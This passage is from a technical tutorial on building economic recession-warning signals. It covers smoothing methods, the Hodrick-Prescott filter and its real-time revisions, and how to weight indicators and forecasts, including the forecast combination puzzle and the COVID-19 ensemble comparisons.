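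The storm also affects the signal in later months. In month 6 the storm reading drops out of the three-month average, which falls from 0.412 to 0.401 even though all three indicators got worse that month. Exponential smoothing never drops a reading completely. In month 7 the storm still lifts the signal to 0.452, compared with 0.442 without the storm, and this brings the alarm forward by a month.

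In *Forecasting with moving averages*, Nau (2014) says it is worse, on the whole, for a moving average to change suddenly when a large old value drops out than to react strongly to a new one. He also describes a compromise, the tapered moving average, which gives the newest and oldest readings half the weight of the others. In a five-month average, a freak reading then enters with a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/5. The average age of the readings is still two months, and the share of noise variance left after smoothing rises only from 20% to 22%.

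### Choosing how much to smooth

A common method is to choose the setting that would have best predicted the next reading. Nau tries this on a series of 99 observations that moves in irregular cycles with almost no trend. The table combines his results with the formulas above. Forecast error here is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss.

| Readings averaged (*n*) | Matching *a* | Noise variance left | Average age | Error, moving average | Error, exponential smoothing |
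|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 121.8 | 121.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 1 | 104.2 | 101.1 |
| 5 | 0.33 (Nau used 0.30) | 20% | 2 | 101.6 | 98.4 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 11% | 4 | 104.0 | 99.6 |
| 19 | 0.1 | 5% | 9 | 118.0 | 106.1 |

Averaging three readings instead of one removes two-thirds of the noise variance and adds one period of delay. Averaging nine instead of three removes only another 22 percentage points and adds three more periods. Forecast errors differ little across the middle settings, and Nau concludes that any *a* from about 0.2 to 0.5 is about equally good for this series. But the average age of the data is four periods at 0.2 and one period at 0.5. For an alarm, those three extra periods could use up much of an indicator's lead.

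Choosing the setting by forecast error can also give the wrong answer. This measure counts a miss in a calm month as heavily as an equal miss just before a recession, and it ignores which side of the threshold the signal is on. When the data have a trend, light smoothing also tends to give a lower error, however noisy the data are, because a slow average falls behind. In the running example, the error is 0.081 with no smoothing and 0.110 with *a* = 0.5, and no value of *a* below 1 gives a lower error than no smoothing. A forecaster who minimised this error would therefore not smooth at all and would have no protection against the storm.

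Until 2008, the OECD used a different rule, which Gyomai and Guidetti call "month for cyclical dominance". It compares how far the noise and the underlying cycle typically move a series, and picks the shortest span over which the cycle moves it further, up to a maximum of six months. Suppose noise typically changes a series by 2.5 points over any span, while the cycle moves it by one point a month. The cycle moves the series two points in two months, which is less than the noise, but three points in three months, so the rule picks a three-month average. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on the noise in each series, but not on how much harm a late alarm would do.

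For an alarm, it makes more sense to run the whole procedure on past events with each smoothing setting and compare the false alarms, missed events and lead times. The threshold should be reset for each setting, because a less noisy signal can often have a lower one. In the running example, exponential smoothing with a threshold of 0.40 raises the alarm in month 6, the same month as the unsmoothed signal with a threshold of 0.45, and gives no false alarm when the storm hits in month 3.

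Choosing the setting that gave the earliest past alarms is risky, though. Michaillat tried moving averages of up to 12 months and ten values of *a*, and found that selecting rules by how early their first alarms came gave the worst results on later episodes.

### Holt's method for a series with a trend

Simple exponential smoothing lags behind a rising series because each update starts from last month's level. Holt's method starts from where the series would be if its recent trend had continued. It tracks a level *L* and a trend *T*, the expected change per month:

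*L*(*t*) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + (1 − *a*) × [*L*(*t*−1) + *T*(*t*−1)]

*T*(*t*) = *b* × [*L*(*t*) − *L*(*t*−1)] + (1 − *b*) × *T*(*t*−1)

The forecast for *k* months ahead is *L*(*t*) + *k* × *T*(*t*). The second constant, *b*, controls how quickly the trend adapts. If a series rises in a straight line, the trend estimate settles at the true slope and the lag disappears.

In the running example, with a start at 0.200, no initial trend, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the level is 0.422 in month 6 and 0.456 in month 7, so the alarm comes in month 7, one month earlier than with simple exponential smoothing. Raising *b* to 0.5 and basing the alarm on the forecast for the following month could bring it forward to month 6, when that forecast is 0.524. But if the storm hits in month 3, the same settings produce a false alarm, because the method treats part of the jump as a trend and forecasts 0.463 for month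 4. Nau advises keeping *b* at or below 0.1 in most cases, because larger values make the method unstable.

Minimising one-step forecast error can also give a poor estimate of the trend. When Nau let software choose both constants, it set *b* to 0.008, so low that the estimated trend hardly changed. The forecast sloped gently upwards although the series seemed to have turned down. Setting *b* to 0.1 by hand produced a more plausible trend and raised the error only from 98.9 to 100.9. The trend contributes so little to a one-step forecast that the error is a weak guide to whether the trend is right.

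### One-sided and two-sided filters

A filter is any rule that turns a series into a smoother one or separates its trend from its cycle. The methods so far are one-sided, because they use only current and past readings. A two-sided filter also uses later readings. A centred three-month average, for instance, is the mean of a month's reading and the readings for the months before and after it.

In the running example, the centred average for month 6 is (0.387 + 0.500 + 0.470) ÷ 3 = 0.452. On a chart, this signal crosses the threshold in month 6, with no apparent delay, but the forecaster cannot calculate it until the month-7 figures arrive. It equals the ordinary three-month average for month 7, plotted one month earlier. Two-sided filters are useful for studying the past, but a back-test that dates their alarms to the middle month uses data the forecaster did not yet have.

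A two-sided filter has no later readings to use for the newest month, so its weights change. *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis* (2008) examines filters that fit a smooth curve through the readings around each date, such as the Henderson filter. At the latest date, the Henderson filter puts nearly all its weight on the latest reading, so the trend estimate is little more than that reading with its noise still in it.

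### The Hodrick-Prescott filter at the end of the record

The Hodrick-Prescott filter is a popular two-sided way to separate an economic series into a trend and a cycle, and the OECD uses it in its leading indicators. It chooses the trend values *g*(*t*) that minimise

sum of [*y*(*t*) − *g*(*t*)]² + *λ* × sum of {[*g*(*t*) − *g*(*t*−1)] − [*g*(*t*−1) − *g*(*t*−2)]}²

The first sum penalises distance from the data *y*(*t*), and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The trend equals the data when *λ* is 0 and approaches a straight line as *λ* grows. The usual value of *λ* for quarterly data is 1,600.

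In the middle of the record, readings from later quarters help show whether a rise was lasting or temporary. At the end there are no later readings, so the trend follows the newest figures more closely. The formulas in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) imply that, with *λ* = 1,600, a quarter's own figure has a weight of about 6% in its trend estimate when it is far from either end of the record, and about 20% when it is the newest. The estimate for that quarter can change a good deal as more data arrive.

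A forecaster can make the HP filter one-sided by refitting it each quarter and keeping only the newest trend value. *The Holt-Winters filter and the one-sided HP filter* shows that Holt's method produces nearly the same trend. For *λ* = 1,600, the matching smoothing constants are roughly *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.11. The one-sided filter uses no future data, but its trend still follows the newest figures more closely than the final trend will.

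*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) examined estimates of the US output gap, the percentage difference between an economy's output and its trend. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, it compared an early estimate, based on the data available at the time, with a final estimate based on the data of early 2000. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the correlation between the two was only 0.49, and they had opposite signs in 41% of quarters. The revisions had a standard deviation of 1.81 percentage points, compared with 1.65 for the final gap itself.

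Repeating the exercise with the final data, cut off at each date, left only the revisions that came from adding later quarters. These had a standard deviation of 1.59 points. Revisions to the published statistics accounted for 0.65 points, so better statistics would have helped only a little.

The errors were especially unhelpful in the quarters around the start of recessions, when the real-time estimate of the gap was on average 2.38 points too low. The economy was well above its trend, but the trend estimate had risen with it, which would have weakened a recession warning based on overheating.

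Orphanides and van Norden tested eight methods, and in all of them the revisions were about as large as the output gap itself. With a straight-line trend, early and final estimates had a correlation of 0.89, but the early estimates were so persistently low that they had the wrong sign in 49% of quarters. Adding inflation data to the models didn't make them more reliable.

Later evidence is mixed. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) finds that Hodrick-Prescott estimates for the euro area were never very far from the final ones, but converged on them slowly. That test starts in 2015 and uses revised data throughout, so it is easier than the American one. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* reports that the central bank's own estimates no longer have the downward bias of the 1980s, but that the revisions are still as large as the gap.

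### Hamilton's critique and the replies

Hamilton (2018) makes a broader case against the Hodrick-Prescott filter. His main test case is a random walk, a series whose next change is unpredictable. Stock prices and consumer spending are both close to random walks, but after filtering, their cyclical parts became highly predictable from their own past and from each other. Hamilton argues that the filter, not the economy, produces these patterns.

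Hamilton also objects to the usual value of *λ*, 1,600. Hodrick and Prescott chose it because they considered a 5% cyclical movement about as unusual as a change of one-eighth of a percentage point in the trend's growth, and (5 ÷ 0.125)² = 1,600. Hamilton estimated *λ* from a range of economic series and got values of around 1 or lower. With *λ* = 1 the trend hardly differs from the data, so the filter would be of little use.

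His alternative is to regress each quarter's value on the four most recent quarterly values as of two years earlier. The cycle is the part the regression doesn't predict. For a random walk, this is the change over two years.

Moura (2022), in a reply to Hamilton also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, argues that Hamilton's method has similar faults. If the cycle is the change over eight quarters, neighbouring values share seven of their eight quarterly changes, so their correlation is 7/8 even if those changes are completely random. For stock prices and consumption, the correlations between neighbouring quarters were 0.89 and 0.90 with Hamilton's method, and 0.76 and 0.81 with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The trend from Hamilton's method also trails the data by two years, and the choice of a two-year horizon is a matter of judgement.

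Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, accept Hamilton's criticisms but judge measures of excessive credit by how well they warn of crises. They compare several such measures using data from 42 economies with 34 banking crises. The standard measure is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its one-sided Hodrick-Prescott trend, with *λ* = 400,000 because credit cycles are much longer than business cycles. No other measure was significantly better at distinguishing the three years before a crisis from other periods.

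Hamilton's method did poorly when its regression was estimated only on data up to each date, because the coefficients kept changing. It often beat the other measures when the regression was estimated on the whole record. Someone relying on a back-test that used the whole-record estimates would have chosen a method that did poorly in real time.

This is good evidence that a one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter can be useful for warnings despite its statistical faults. It is weaker evidence that the filter is necessary, because the five-year change in the credit ratio did about as well without a trend estimate. The test also used revised data instead of the figures available at the time.

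### When the order of steps matters

As noted earlier, rescaling with a fixed range and smoothing with a moving average give the same result in either order. This also holds for exponential smoothing, whose weights also add up to 1, if the starting value is on the same scale as the data. Similarly, the forecaster can smooth before or after taking a weighted average of several indicators, provided that every indicator gets the same smoothing. The forecaster in the running example can therefore smooth each indicator or only the composite, and the alarm date will be the same.

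The threshold has to change if the forecaster takes the range from the smoothed data. Over the eight months, claims run from 208,000 to 252,000, but their three-month averages run only from 210,700 to 242,700. The month 7 average of 234,000 therefore scores 0.59 on the unsmoothed range and 0.73 on the smoothed range. With the same threshold, the higher score makes an alarm more likely without any new information.

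Ranks also depend on whether the forecaster ranks or averages first. If the forecaster ranks claims over the eight months and then averages the scores for months 5 to 7, the result is 0.75. If they average first, month 7 has the fifth-lowest of the six averages and scores 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

The order of smoothing and combining also matters for a minimum indicator. Suppose one indicator scores 0.2 and then 0.6, while another scores 0.6 and then 0.2. The lower score is 0.2 in both months, so smoothing the minimum gives 0.2. Averaging each indicator over the two months first gives 0.4 for both, so their minimum is 0.4. With the same smoothing, smoothing first never gives a lower value than smoothing the minimum, so at a given threshold it never raises the alarm later. The Michez rule, a recession rule that Michaillat and Saez built from unemployment and job vacancies, smooths first. In the running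 example the order makes no difference, because claims have the lowest score every month.

Capping extreme scores usually works better before smoothing than after. If claims reach 700 thousand in month 3 alone, their score on the original range is 5. Capping that score at 1 before smoothing gives a three-month average of 0.45 in month 4. Smoothing first gives an average of 1.78, which the cap then reduces to 1, so a single reading keeps the claims score at its maximum for three months.

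## Choosing weights

So far the running example has given claims, orders and the spread a weight of one third each. Suppose the forecaster trusts claims more than the other two series, gives claims a weight of *w* and splits the rest equally. In month 6 the danger scores are 0.40 for claims, 0.60 for orders and 0.50 for the spread, so the composite signal is

0.40*w* + 0.55(1 − *w*) = 0.55 − 0.15*w*

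This reaches the threshold of 0.45 if *w* is two thirds or less. The table gives the unsmoothed signal for several weights, with the month of the alarm in bold.

| Weight on claims | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.450** | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.650 |
| 1/3 | 0.387 | **0.500** | 0.470 | 0.607 |
| 2/3 | 0.323 | **0.450** | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| 0.8 | 0.298 | 0.430 | 0.393 | **0.546** |
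| 1 | 0.260 | 0.400 | 0.360 | **0.520** |

The alarm stays in month 6 for any weight on claims above zero and up to two thirds. Above two thirds, it moves to month 8, because claims improved in month 7. With no weight on claims, it comes in month 5.

Weights matter more when the signal barely reaches the threshold. The three-month average of the equally weighted signal triggers an alarm in month 7, at 0.452, and raising the weight on claims from 33% to 35% delays the alarm to month 8.

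### The best weights for two forecasts

Most of the theory of weights is about combining several forecasts of the same quantity, such as next quarter's growth. A regression can turn an indicator into such a forecast. If the forecast from claims is *a* + *b* × (claims score), a weight of 0.4 on the forecast puts a weight of 0.4*b* on the score.

In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts. Suppose that both are unbiased, meaning that their errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ average zero. The errors have standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and a correlation of *ρ*. If forecast 1 has a weight of *w* and forecast 2 has the rest, the error of the combination is

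*e* = *w* × *e*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *e*₂

and its variance is

*V*(*w*) = *w*²*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂

The variance is lowest where its derivative is zero:

2*wσ*₁² − 2(1 − *w*)*σ*₂² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂ = 0

Solving for *w* gives the optimal weight on forecast 1:

*w** = (*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

The denominator is the variance of *e*₁ − *e*₂. Putting *w** back into the formula for the variance gives the lowest variance that any weights can achieve:

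*V** = *σ*₁²*σ*₂²(1 − *ρ*²) ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight on forecast 1 is 0.84 ÷ 1.24 = 0.68. With a correlation of 0.9, the weight is 0.36 ÷ 0.28 = 1.29, so forecast 2 has a weight of −0.29. The table compares the optimal weights with simpler choices, including weights that ignore the correlation.

| Scheme | Weight on forecast 1, *ρ* = 0.5 | Error variance | Weight on forecast 1, *ρ* = 0.9 | Error variance |
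|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 alone | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Ignoring the correlation | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Optimum | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 0.98 |

At the higher correlation, the equal average is worse than forecast 1 alone. With these standard deviations, this is true whenever the correlation is above 0.65. The two forecasts' errors are then so similar that averaging cancels little, and the average still includes the larger errors of forecast 2.

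A negative weight makes sense when one forecast exaggerates the other's mistakes. If forecast 2 is above forecast 1, both are probably too high, and the best guess is a little below forecast 1. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is less than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger one. That ratio is 0.83 here.

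Negative weights can make the combined forecast much less accurate if the relationship between the forecasts changes. If the forecaster sets weights of 1.29 and −0.29 and the correlation then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the error variance rises to 1.33, compared with 0.91 under equal weights.

### Estimating weights from past errors

Nobody knows the true variances and correlations, so the forecaster has to estimate them from past errors. The simplest method ignores the correlations and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance:

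*w*ᵢ = (1/*s*ᵢ²) ÷ sum over all forecasts *j* of (1/*s*ⱼ²)

Here *s*ᵢ² is the mean squared error of forecast *i* over some past period. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, also traces this method to Bates and Granger. Bates and Granger also proposed versions that use only the latest errors or give older errors less weight. These versions adapt when one forecast gets better or worse, but their weights are noisier because they rely on less data.

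Later researchers varied how strongly the weights respond to past errors. Stock and Watson raised each mean squared error to a power *k* before inverting it. With *k* = 0 the weights are equal. If the mean squared errors are 1 and 1.44, the better forecast gets a weight of 0.59 with *k* = 1 and 0.86 with *k* = 5. Another version uses only the forecasts' ranks, giving three forecasts weights in proportion to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 55%, 27% and 18%. One very large error therefore cannot reduce a forecast's weight to almost nothing.

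The full Bates-Granger optimum also uses the correlations between the forecast errors. For any number of forecasts, the forecaster inverts the covariance matrix of the errors. Each forecast's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse, divided by the sum of all the entries in the inverse.

Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that a regression can do the same job. With two forecasts, the equation is

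*y* − *f*₂ = *w* × (*f*₁ − *f*₂) + error

and the estimated slope is the Bates-Granger weight. They also considered regressions in which the weights need not add up to one, with or without a constant. A constant corrects a forecast that is always too high or too low, and free weights can tone down forecasts that swing too much. Granger and Ramanathan preferred the most flexible version, with a constant and free weights. Wang and colleagues cite later work that found regression weights very poor when there are many forecasts, and other work in which banning negative weights made them at least as accurate as a simple average.

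| Scheme | What the forecaster estimates | Number with 3 forecasts | Number with 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse error variance | one variance per forecast | 3 | 10 |
| Bates-Granger optimum | all variances and covariances | 6 | 55 |
| Regression with a constant and free weights | one coefficient per forecast and a constant | 4 | 11 |

Forecasters often compare several weighting schemes. *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (2026), for example, starts with 17 models, drops the four with the largest errors in 2018 and 2019, and combines the other 13 in three ways: with equal weights, with weights inversely proportional to each model's percentage error, and with regressions that allow only positive weights.

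### Principal components and factor models

The methods above compare forecasts with what happened. A forecaster can also derive weights from the indicators alone, by looking for the movement they have in common. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised indicators

*a*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*z*ₙ

that has the largest possible variance when the squares of the weights add up to one. In matrix terms, the weights are the eigenvector that belongs to the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix.

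The Chicago Fed National Activity Index is built this way. In its background paper, the Chicago Fed (2026), one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, describes the index as a weighted average of 85 monthly indicators. They cover production and income (23 series), the labour market (24), consumption and housing (15), and sales, orders and inventories (23). The bank makes the index in four steps:

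1. Convert series that have a trend, such as employment, into growth rates or another form without one.
2. Convert every series to z-scores.
3. Calculate the first principal component of all 85 series.
4. Convert the result to z-scores as well, so that zero means growth at its trend rate.

About a third of the series arrive too late for the first release, so the bank fills in projected values and corrects them a month later. It also re-estimates the weights every month, but this has changed the index's history only slightly.

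The weights hardly matter when all 85 series move together, but they matter when the series diverge, because they then determine which series have the most influence on the signal. In the running example, the danger scores for claims, orders and the spread move together over the eight months. The correlation is 0.92 between claims and orders, 0.97 between claims and the spread, and 0.85 between orders and the spread. The first principal component accounts for 94% of their variance and gives them weights of 34%, 33% and 33%, which leave the alarm in month 6.

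Principal component analysis sets weights without using data on the event the forecaster wants to predict, which can be a serious weakness in a warning signal. Suppose that three of four indicators measure employment and correlate at 0.9 with one another, while the fourth correlates at 0.3 with each of them. The fourth indicator gets only 13% of the weight, even if it is the only one that leads recessions. A forecaster using this method needs to choose the indicators carefully, because the largest group of similar series will dominate the index.

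The Chicago Fed index is a coincident indicator, but it has signalled recessions quickly. In the release of 24 March 2008, its three-month average indicated that a recession had begun in December 2007, eight months before the NBER announced the same date. But the bank warns that it chose the alarm thresholds with hindsight, using revised data.

A dynamic factor model adds an explicit description of how the common movement *F* behaves over time:

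*z*ᵢ(*t*) = *λ*ᵢ*F*(*t*) + *u*ᵢ(*t*)

*F*(*t*) = *φF*(*t*−1) + *v*(*t*)

Here *λ*ᵢ measures how strongly indicator *i* responds to the common factor, *u*ᵢ is the indicator's own noise, *φ* measures how persistent the factor is, and *v* is the new shock each month. If the noise is independent across indicators and over time, the estimate of *F* weights each current reading in proportion to *λ*ᵢ divided by the variance of *u*ᵢ. When all the *λ*ᵢ are equal, this is inverse-variance weighting. The model also uses past readings, so it smooths and weights in one step, and it can work with whichever indicators have already arrived. However, it has more parameters, and its assumed equations may be wrong. The Chicago Fed has since developed another activity index, with a new estimation method that can handle many more indicators than the original 85.

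### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Estimated weights often do worse than equal ones, although in theory optimal weights never can. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after forecasting output growth in seven developed countries with many small models, each based on one predictor. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Stock and Watson's best weighting schemes were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. Simple methods have also done well in forecasting competitions. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, a plain average came third for yearly data.

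Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from short records. The two-forecast example shows how large this effect is. If the estimated weight varies around the optimum independently of the new forecast errors, it raises the error variance of the combination by

variance of the estimated weight × variance of (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

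Estimating a regression weight from *T* past forecasts increases the error variance by about *V** ÷ *T*, where *V** is the error variance with the true weight. With a correlation of 0.5 and *T* = 30, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.15 around its true value of 0.68. The error variance rises from 0.871 to about 0.900, still slightly below the 0.910 from equal weights. With *T* = 20, it rises to about 0.915, so equal weights do better.

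Claeskens and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They generated 30 observations of an artificial series and combined two forecasts of the next one, one based on the latest observation and the other on the observation before it. They repeated this a million times for each setting. The forecasts used the true parameters, so the only uncertainty came from the weights.

When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights, close to the 1/30 (3.3%) that the formula predicts. In a second set of 13 settings, most with forecasts of unequal accuracy, the estimated optimal weights ranged from about 16% better than equal weights to about 4% worse, and were worse in seven settings. Inverse-variance weights were up to 14% better than equal weights and never more than 0.5% worse. These results support Smith and Wallis's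 advice to ignore the correlations between errors when estimating weights.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, examined how large it is likely to be. With *N* forecasts, the expected cost of estimating the weights is about

*V** × (*N* − 1) ÷ *T*

so ten forecasts cost nine times as much as two for the same *V**. They took predictions of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019, and found 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had made predictions for the same periods more than 40 times. On new data, equal weights beat the estimated optimum in about half the groups. The groups share many forecasters and periods, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate tests would provide.

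Optimal weights had little to gain over equal weights in the survey because most pairs of forecasters had similar error variances and high positive correlations. Equal weights are exactly optimal when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum, and these forecasters were close to that. Elliott and Liao then drew random correlation matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In nearly all cases with seven forecasts and 100 observations, estimating the weights added more error than optimal weights could remove. With 200 observations, this was still true in 90% of cases.

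*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that if all the probability forecasts in a pool are equally accurate on average, the best fixed weights are those that maximise the expected disagreement within the pool. A forecaster with no evidence that some forecasts are more accurate or more distinctive than others has no reason to depart from equal weights.

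*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that estimating the weights adds very little to the uncertainty of a comparison between two schemes, and that standard tests cannot detect the difference between them. In the two-forecast example, the optimal weights lower the error variance from 0.910 to 0.871. If the errors are normal and independent over time, the expected difference in squared errors would reach twice its standard error only after about 365 forecasts, or thirty years of monthly data. Estimating the weights may still reduce accuracy, but the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, while the noise in a measured difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*T*, so the noise can easily hide the loss.

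Estimated weights can also fail because the economy changes. In 2004, Hendry and Clements showed that a simple average may beat estimated weights when all the models are imperfect and the series suddenly shifts to a new level. After such a shift, the weights still reflect the earlier period. A study of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters found some promising results for complex schemes, but their advantage over a simple average became unclear when the test included the financial crisis. A warning signal has to work in such periods.

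Published results may overstate how well simple averages perform. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that researchers usually remove bad models before combining the rest, and equal weights are bound to do well when the remaining models are of similar quality. They also suspect publication bias, because researchers have little reason to draw attention to cases where a simple average did badly.

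### Shrinking towards equality

A forecaster can compromise by moving the estimated weights part of the way towards equal ones:

final weight = (1 − *s*) × estimated weight + *s* × (1/*N*)

The forecaster keeps the estimated weights when *s* = 0 and uses equal weights when *s* = 1. In the two-forecast example, setting *s* to 0.5 changes an estimated weight of 0.68 to 0.59.

The best value of *s* balances the cost of estimation against the loss from using equal weights:

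*s* = cost of estimation ÷ (cost of estimation + loss from equal weights)

With a correlation of 0.5 and 30 past forecasts, estimating the weights adds 0.029 to the expected error variance and using equal weights adds 0.039, so *s* is 0.43. The expected error variance is then 0.888, compared with 0.900 for the estimated weights and 0.910 for equal ones. In practice the forecaster doesn't know how much equal weights add and has to guess or estimate *s*, which reduces this gain.

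Other methods have a similar effect. Bayesian methods start with equal weights as the prior and move away from them as evidence accumulates. Diebold and Shin's method, described by Wang and colleagues, drops some forecasts and shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. Capping the weight of any single forecast is a cruder safeguard.

Shrinkage can also keep weights too close to equal. Elliott and Liao tested it in a case with eight forecasts, where the best combination was the average of two of them and the other six were almost identical to one another. With 100 past observations, equal weights gave an error variance of 1.735, shrinkage 1.702 and ordinary regression weights 1.614. Their own method, which searches for the group of forecasts whose plain average had the lowest past error, gave 1.530, close to the 1.500 achievable with perfect knowledge. This case was ideal for their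 method, which did slightly worse than averaging all the forecasts when correlations were drawn at random.

### When trained weights win

Trained weights, which are based on past performance, help most when some forecasts are consistently better than others. In a simple example from Qian and colleagues, one forecast uses the correct model and another always predicts the historical average. With a long record, the best combination ignores the second forecast. Weighting the two equally adds a quarter of the variance of the predictable part of the series to the error variance. If the predictable and unpredictable parts have the same variance, the equal average has an error variance 25% higher than that of the correct model.

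Qian and colleagues distinguish matching the best forecast in the pool from the harder task of beating every forecast in it. Having to find the best single forecast unavoidably adds some error, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts. When the record is long, the error added by having to find the best weights grows almost in proportion to that number. A forecaster who expects one model to dominate can therefore search for it with a record too short to estimate a full set of weights. They also suggest adding the simple average to the pool as another forecast, so that a trained method can choose it when it works best.

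Training the weights can also work when a forecaster has many similar series to learn from. In the M4 competition, the method that came second learned to weight nine models using 42 features of each series, such as its trend and seasonality. It could learn from all 100,000 series, so its weights did not depend on one short record. Someone forecasting recessions in a single country has no such collection, although data from other countries may help.

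Forecasts of COVID-19 provide a rare test in which researchers fixed the methods before the data came in. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021) reports that trained weights gave no substantial and consistent improvement over an equally weighted median from April to September 2020.

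Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, continued the comparison until March 2022. Each model received a score for its errors over the previous 12 weeks, relative to a baseline that projected the latest value forward. Lower scores were better. The trained ensemble used the ten best models, with weights of

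*w*ᵢ = exp(−*θ* × score of model *i*) ÷ sum over all models *j* of exp(−*θ* × score of model *j*)

With *θ* = 0 the weights are equal, and a larger *θ* gives the better models more weight. If two models have scores of 0.8 and 1.2, the better one gets 60% of the weight with *θ* = 1 and 88% with *θ* = 5. Each week, the researchers chose the *θ* that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks, using only data available at the time.

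During method development, up to April 2021, the trained ensembles did better than the untrained ones for cases and deaths combined. In the test from May 2021 to March 2022, they did better for deaths but worse for cases. For deaths, the trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median nearly every week.

Ray and colleagues think the difference arose mainly because cases lead deaths. A good model of deaths could use recent cases to predict a turn, and the same few models stayed among the most accurate. No comparably good leading indicator was available for cases. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and the trained ensemble began to give it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

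Limiting any single model to 20% or 30% of the weight would have made the case forecasts much better, mostly around the peaks. The researchers found this only in hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than the main test. From January 2022, the Hub limited each model to 30% of the weight in its trained forecasts.

In Europe, trained ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so many countries had forecasts from just a few of the ten selected models. The results for deaths in the United States are good evidence that training can work, but the same method failed when the rankings were unstable or forecasts were missing.

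### Matching the scheme to the record

For two forecasts, the formulas above give the length of record at which estimated optimal weights begin to beat equal ones:

*T* = 4*σ*₁²*σ*₂²(1 − *ρ*²) ÷ (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²)²

The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Larger error standard deviation ÷ smaller | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 420 | 315 | 80 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 82 | 21 |
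| 1.2 | 30 | 22 | 6 |

The forecaster may need decades of monthly data if one forecast's typical error is only 5% larger than the other's, but two or three years may be enough if it is 20% larger. These figures are optimistic because they assume independent errors and a stable relationship between the forecasts. The approximation is also rough for very short records. With more forecasts, the required record grows in proportion to the number of weights to estimate, unless the possible gain grows too.

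Forecasters can also overestimate how much information monthly data contain. US data from 1967 to 2025 include only eight recessions, too few to estimate a covariance matrix and hardly enough to rank indicators by how well they warned of recessions. Equal weights are the sensible default for that purpose. A forecaster with several decades of data on a monthly target, such as industrial production, could try inverse-variance weights, which lose little accuracy compared with equal weights when the forecasts are equally good.

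The longer record is useful only if the past still resembles the present. Forecasters can check this by estimating the weights separately on each half of the record. If a series has a weight of 0.6 in one half and 0.2 in the other, the forecaster should shrink the weights heavily or keep them equal. Shortening the estimation window instead is risky because the weights may favour a model that has just had its best months, as they did in the COVID-19 waves.

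Even with stable weights, a combined forecast can have persistent errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) shows that if the errors of two forecasts persist from one period to the next, the error of their weighted average generally does too. A combination that has been too high for several months will probably be too high next month, so the forecaster can subtract part of the recent error from the next forecast without changing the weights.

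When forecasts are highly correlated, the forecaster should decide whether to drop or combine any of them before choosing weights. If one of two similar forecasts is clearly better, dropping the other is safer than giving it a negative weight. If they are about equally good, the forecaster can average them and treat the result as one forecast. Wang and colleagues describe a more general version, which sorts forecasts into groups by past performance, averages within each group and then estimates weights for the groups.

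Without such grouping, equal weights can give several similar series too much combined influence. If the forecaster in the running example added four more series almost identical to jobless claims, the five together would receive five sevenths of the total weight, or 71%, and the alarm would move from month 6 to month 8.

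## Minimum rules, votes and diffusion indexes

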